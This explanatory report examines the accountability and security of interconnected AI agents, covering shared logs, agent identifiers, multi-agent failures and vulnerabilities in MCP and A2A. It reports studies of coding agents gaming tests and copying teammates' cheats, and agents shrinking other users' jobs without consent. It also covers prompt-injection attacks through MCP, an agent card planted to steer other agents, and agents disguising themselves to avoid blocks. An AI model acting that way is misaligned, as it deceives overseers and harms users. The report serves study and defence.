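Privacy is another reason to refuse to share logs. A's record of the conversation may include why the traveller is going to Oslo, perhaps for medical treatment, which B doesn't need to know. B's log might reveal which airlines pay B the highest commission, the kind of detail that A2A lets an agent keep private.

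A company's refusal to share its log proves little about whether it was at fault. A company whose log clears it would want to share it, but might still refuse for good reasons, such as protecting privacy or trade secrets. A company at fault can give the same reasons to hide what happened.

An investigation may also cost more than it is worth. If one employee at each of the three companies spends half an hour on the wrong flight at €40 an hour, the inquiry costs €60, a third of the ticket price. A rule on who refunds first, like the one for British bank payments, would be better for the traveller. The logs would then be useful mainly for investigating larger losses and finding recurring faults.

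Companies could settle many disputes without opening their internal records. A and B could sign each message they exchange and keep each other's signed copies. These copies would show whether A asked for the 14th, but would contain nothing that the other company had not already seen. Where these messages are not enough, an intermediary like the one Chan and colleagues propose for names could hold logs and disclose the relevant entries only in a dispute.

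### Why an agent's maker might avoid a label

Chan and colleagues propose that identifiers could be used, among other things, to stop a particular agent that is causing harm. A platform can also use them to stop an agent that merely competes with it. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block its Assistant, and Amazon's later block on Meta's Muse suggests that the concern about being blocked was realistic.

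Suppose 60 of 100 websites admit every visitor, 10 admit agents only if they identify themselves, and 30 turn away any agent they recognise. An agent with a label can use 70 sites. A disguised agent can use 90 if nobody detects it. Write *w* for the number of sites that require a label, *b* for the number that block agents, and *p* for the share of disguised agents that those sites catch. On reach alone, the label pays only if

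*w* > *b*(1 − *p*).

With these invented figures, the 30 sites would have to catch more than two-thirds of disguised agents. Possible lawsuits and lost partnerships raise the cost of disguising an agent, especially for a large company. But a small company whose agent runs on users' own computers may do better without a label, and that unlabeled agent would be the hardest to trace after a mistake.

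Chan and colleagues suggest making the channel for agents more attractive than the one for people, with faster responses and higher request limits. In 2025 they thought this might be urgent, because agents still had difficulty with websites made for people but would soon improve. Comet and the Doubao phone have since shown that agents can use such interfaces well enough to worry the platforms that own them, so a separate channel now has to offer more for agents to use it.

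Identifiers also create risks for users. If someone leaked the activity linked to an identifier, attackers could pick out valuable targets and plant malicious instructions on the sites those targets' agents visit most. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers. An identifier that shows only that a verified person or company stands behind the agent would partly address these risks. B could then turn away anonymous agents without learning which company made the traveller's agent, and the traveller could still trace the responsible party through the intermediary. This would prevent B from singling out A, but B could still refuse all agents.

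British open banking gave firms a right of access if they identified themselves with a valid certificate. The IETF, the OpenID Foundation and NIST can define a label for agents, but they cannot require a shop or a bank to admit agents that carry it.

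## How cheating, attacks and faults spread between connected agents

The wrong flight date in the previous section affected one traveller, but a failure can reach many more people when agents copy each other's work, compete for the same resource or run on the same faulty software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into three kinds. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to work together, come into conflict when their goals differ, and collude when they cooperate at other people's expense, for instance by keeping prices high. The conditions that make these failures more likely include weak security, information that only some agents hold, and the pattern of links between agents, which can carry an error from one to the next.

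Three experiments published in October and November 2026 measured parts of this. None of them tested collusion.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Coding agents sometimes make a program pass its tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether agents pick this up from one another. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed that test. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish.

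When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Other agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which showed whether the automatic check had accepted each one. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record held only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. They could still see code in the record that passed the faulty test.

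The instructions also affected how often agents cheated. Of 68 lone agents told in a single sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that were not told this.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, it ended at 12 per cent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments, in which Vaid chose what each agent saw, because an agent and its neighbours might all cheat if their problem is easy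 to cheat on.

The timing of a warning mattered. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

Nearly all of this comes from one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study, though, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

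An agent can learn to cheat from others only if it sees how they did their work. Under A2A, a hotel's agent returns a booking without revealing its methods, so a standard like A2A probably carries less of this risk than a shared code repository. But this privacy would make it harder for an honest agent to notice cheating and warn the others.

### Leaving safety to someone else

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were asked to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 a patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the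 minimum needed to reach 95 per cent, would cost at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

Teams of agents chose worse programs than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and 5 points or less for two other models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

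The main explanation for the sepsis result is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Programmers who were each given one part rarely tested the whole program, and those who noticed missed patients often treated the problem as outside their job. Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether anyone tested the finished program, found the harm and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, the single agent's lead shrank from 24 points to 4 after they accounted for those three behaviours. This explanation fits the news task less well.

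Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably close the gap. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file.

A lead like that is hard to appoint across companies. No airline would let a rival's agent rewrite its booking software, and neither MCP nor A2A gives anyone that authority. The owner of a closed platform could appoint one. In an open network, a contract or law can at least name the company that must check the final booking, even if that company cannot repair the others' software.

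### One agent for each user

The teams in that study worked for one client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but draw on the same limited resource, which is closer to what happens when many people's assistants use one shop or calendar. In each of 77 scenarios, run with up to five models, they compared a single coordinating agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

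In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, a team that could exchange messages achieved 30 per cent, and a team that could not achieved 7 per cent. Agents were more passive in larger teams. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82 per cent in teams of 4 to 25 per cent in teams of 16. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did.

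In another setting, personal assistants filled a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user had a particular request, sometimes for a medical reason. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. In 94 to 99 per cent of team runs that ended in an order, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen the message in time in only 47 to 67 per cent, because it had often paid before reading it.

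Direct messages between agents did not always help. When Opus 5 teams had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, they succeeded in 81 per cent of cases without direct messages and 70 per cent with them. The agents could also exchange information through shared patient notes, which all of them could read.

Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to make users' wishes collide, so the results do not show how often agents fail in ordinary use. A coordinator also has to read everybody's request, which competing businesses or strangers may not allow. But some remedies needed no coordinator. At the clinic, the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on what other callers had said and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams that could use messages rose from about 70 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's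 84 per cent. For the shared orders and trips, the researchers changed the MCP server so that an agent could not check out until it had read its messages. When they reran failed orders with Opus 5, 73 per cent succeeded with this change, compared with 46 per cent without it.

### What happens when the protocol changes

None of the three experiments compares an open standard with a closed one. Each used a single system that the researchers controlled, and the agents within a team ran on the same model, so none involved rival companies that might distrust each other. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that agents sharing a budget or a shop affect one another whether or not they have a common protocol. In the computing and food-order settings, cutting off the agents' messages made things worse. The successful remedies gave every agent clearer instructions, put someone in charge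 of the whole task or added a check at the shared resource. A closed platform can do all of these, and a company running an MCP server can at least add the check. The clearest argument for separating agents comes from Vaid, because an agent that never sees a cheat cannot copy it.

A few studies compare protocols. *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Network Protocol and Agora, using the same agents, prompts and tasks. In one test, the researchers shut down three of eight agents every two minutes and let them rejoin. Afterwards, the agents using A2A found answers at 99 per cent of their earlier rate, and those using Agora at 81 per cent. No protocol was best at everything. The researchers' tool for choosing among them picked A2A for recovering from failures but the Agent Network Protocol for a medical task with security tests.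 Companies that choose different protocols need a bridge between them, and a bridge protects messages only as well as the less secure of the two protocols does. *The Cost of a Hop* (2026) compares A2A with another protocol on delay but not on security.

Two studies tested whether MCP makes agents easier to attack than direct connections to the same tools, and their overall results conflict. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) found that attacks succeeded 52.8 per cent of the time with MCP and 26.4 per cent without it, across 847 scenarios and three models. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) found success rates of 62.6 per cent with MCP and 73.5 per cent without it, across 3,250 scenarios and seven models. The first study tested attempts to mislead the AI model, while the second also included conventional software attacks, which explains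 at least part of the difference. Both found that attempts to mislead the model succeeded more often with MCP. All the models tested are now old, and MCP has changed since.

Maloyan and Namiot also measured how isolating MCP servers from one another affects attacks and ordinary tasks. With several servers connected and no isolation, attacks starting from one server succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, and the agents completed 94.2 per cent of their ordinary tasks. Banning data transfers between servers cut the attack success rate to 8.7 per cent, but it also cut task completion to 61.8 per cent. When the agents had to ask the user before each transfer, 31.7 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 87.4 per cent of their tasks.

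### Weaknesses in public servers and agent cards

Anyone can publish an MCP server, and many publishers protect theirs badly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55 per cent let anyone use their tools without logging in. They also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers with OAuth logins that they could test fully, though these servers are not a random sample.

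Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were demonstrations that held nothing sensitive. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, and anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and telephone numbers. The researchers reported the exposure to the company.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, confirmed 640 servers in July 2026, tested 414 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of the tested servers, 91.8 per cent did not use OAuth, though some of those may have used fixed keys instead. In one survey, 41.6 per cent of the 464 servers online were no longer online three days later, which makes their operators hard to warn.

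Scans of published code and listings give much lower figures. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites one scan that found vulnerabilities in 7.2 per cent of 1,899 open-source servers, and another that found 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 directory entries. The second is from Li and Gao's *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), which also found that the directories do not effectively vet what people list. Scans of code or descriptions miss mistakes in how an operator has set up a server, so the lower figures do not contradict the live tests.

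Public use of A2A is much smaller. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Companies may run many A2A agents on private networks that this search could not see. The paper classes 282 of the cards as harmless, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card contained text meant to make other agents recommend its publisher's product. A signature would not have helped, because it proves who published a card, not whether the contents are honest.

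Careless publishers are not the only source of problems. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 publicly recorded flaws by February 2026 in servers, the applications that connect to them, and the software kits used to build both. Most were rated critical or high. *MCPSecBench* (2025) tested 17 kinds of attack on three AI platforms. Defences against most kinds varied, but attacks on the protocol itself worked on all three. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) traces part of the problem to a basic design choice that no server developer can change alone, which is that MCP sends data and instructions to the model through the same channel.

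The most serious incidents of 2026 had other causes. Paliskara and colleagues mention OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the takeover of a public German wiki by a group of OpenAI agents, and stress that such misbehaviour arose even though the agents shared a goal. Neither case shows what happens when rival companies' agents connect through a common standard.

### One flaw, one repair

People who fear a common standard point out that one flaw in it affects everyone who uses it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a standard design makes it easier to write one attack that works on many servers. Supporters of a common standard reply that one repair also helps everyone, and that separate connectors would get less scrutiny.

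Suppose ten assistants each connect to 1,000 tools, as in the earlier example, and 7.2 per cent of connectors are vulnerable with or without a standard, as in the scan of open-source servers. Without a standard, each assistant needs a separate connector for each tool, so 720 of the 10,000 connectors are flawed. With a standard, each tool needs only one server, so 72 of the 1,000 servers are flawed. Each server connects to all ten assistants, so there are still 720 unsafe links, but developers have to make 72 repairs instead of 720.

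The speed of repair matters as well. The following figures are invented. Suppose somebody discloses a flaw in a standard that every agent uses, and half of the agents still at risk install the repair every 7 days. If *h* is that half-life in days, the share still exposed after *t* days is

2^(−*t*/*h*).

Now suppose five standards each serve a fifth of the agents, with half-lives of 7, 14, 30, 60 and 120 days. The flaw may affect only one standard, with each equally likely, or all five because they share a design mistake.

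| Days since disclosure | One standard | Five standards, flaw in one (average) | Five standards, flaw in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 25% | 13% | 65% |
| 30 | 5% | 9% | 47% |
| 90 | under 0.1% | 4% | 22% |

If the flaw is confined to one standard, fragmentation does better than a shared standard for about the first three weeks and worse after that. If all five standards have the flaw, fragmentation never does better. The second case could well arise, because every protocol that feeds outside text to an AI model faces the problem of separating data from instructions.

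Each of the five standards will also have its own flaws. If each has as many as the single standard would, the average agent faces the same number of flaws either way but waits longer for repairs under the five. Its exposure to each flaw averages 1.44 × *h* days, where *h* is the half-life. That is 10 days under the single standard and 67 across the five. Average exposure stays shorter under the single standard as long as its half-life is below 46 days, the average for the five.

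This average leaves out one advantage of fragmentation. A flaw confined to one of the five standards can expose at most a fifth of agents, while a flaw in a single common standard exposes all of them on the first day. This difference matters when damage grows faster than the number of agents affected. For example, travellers can switch airlines if one airline's booking agent fails, but not if every airline's agent fails on the same day.

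A half-life of 7 days is probably optimistic for MCP. Shi and colleagues studied 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers and found that the repaired ones took an average of 37.3 days to fix. Those still open had been public for an average of 92.3 days, and 4 of 41 repairs did not work. These times don't include how long users took to install the repairs. Improvements to the specification also spread slowly. MCP's first version did not require remote servers to have any authentication. Revisions in March, June and November 2025 added increasingly detailed rules, but Zhou and colleagues still found thousands of servers without authentication.

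A single repair therefore helps most when the flaw is in a shared software kit, which a few maintainers can fix for many developers, provided that developers update. Flaws in individual MCP servers are already repaired much as they would be if standards were fragmented, with thousands of publishers fixing their own software at their own speed. Directories could shorten the delay by delisting servers with known flaws, and certifiers could withdraw those servers' certificates. Having several independently written kits for the same standard would also limit how far a programming mistake spreads, but they would all reproduce a mistake in the specification.
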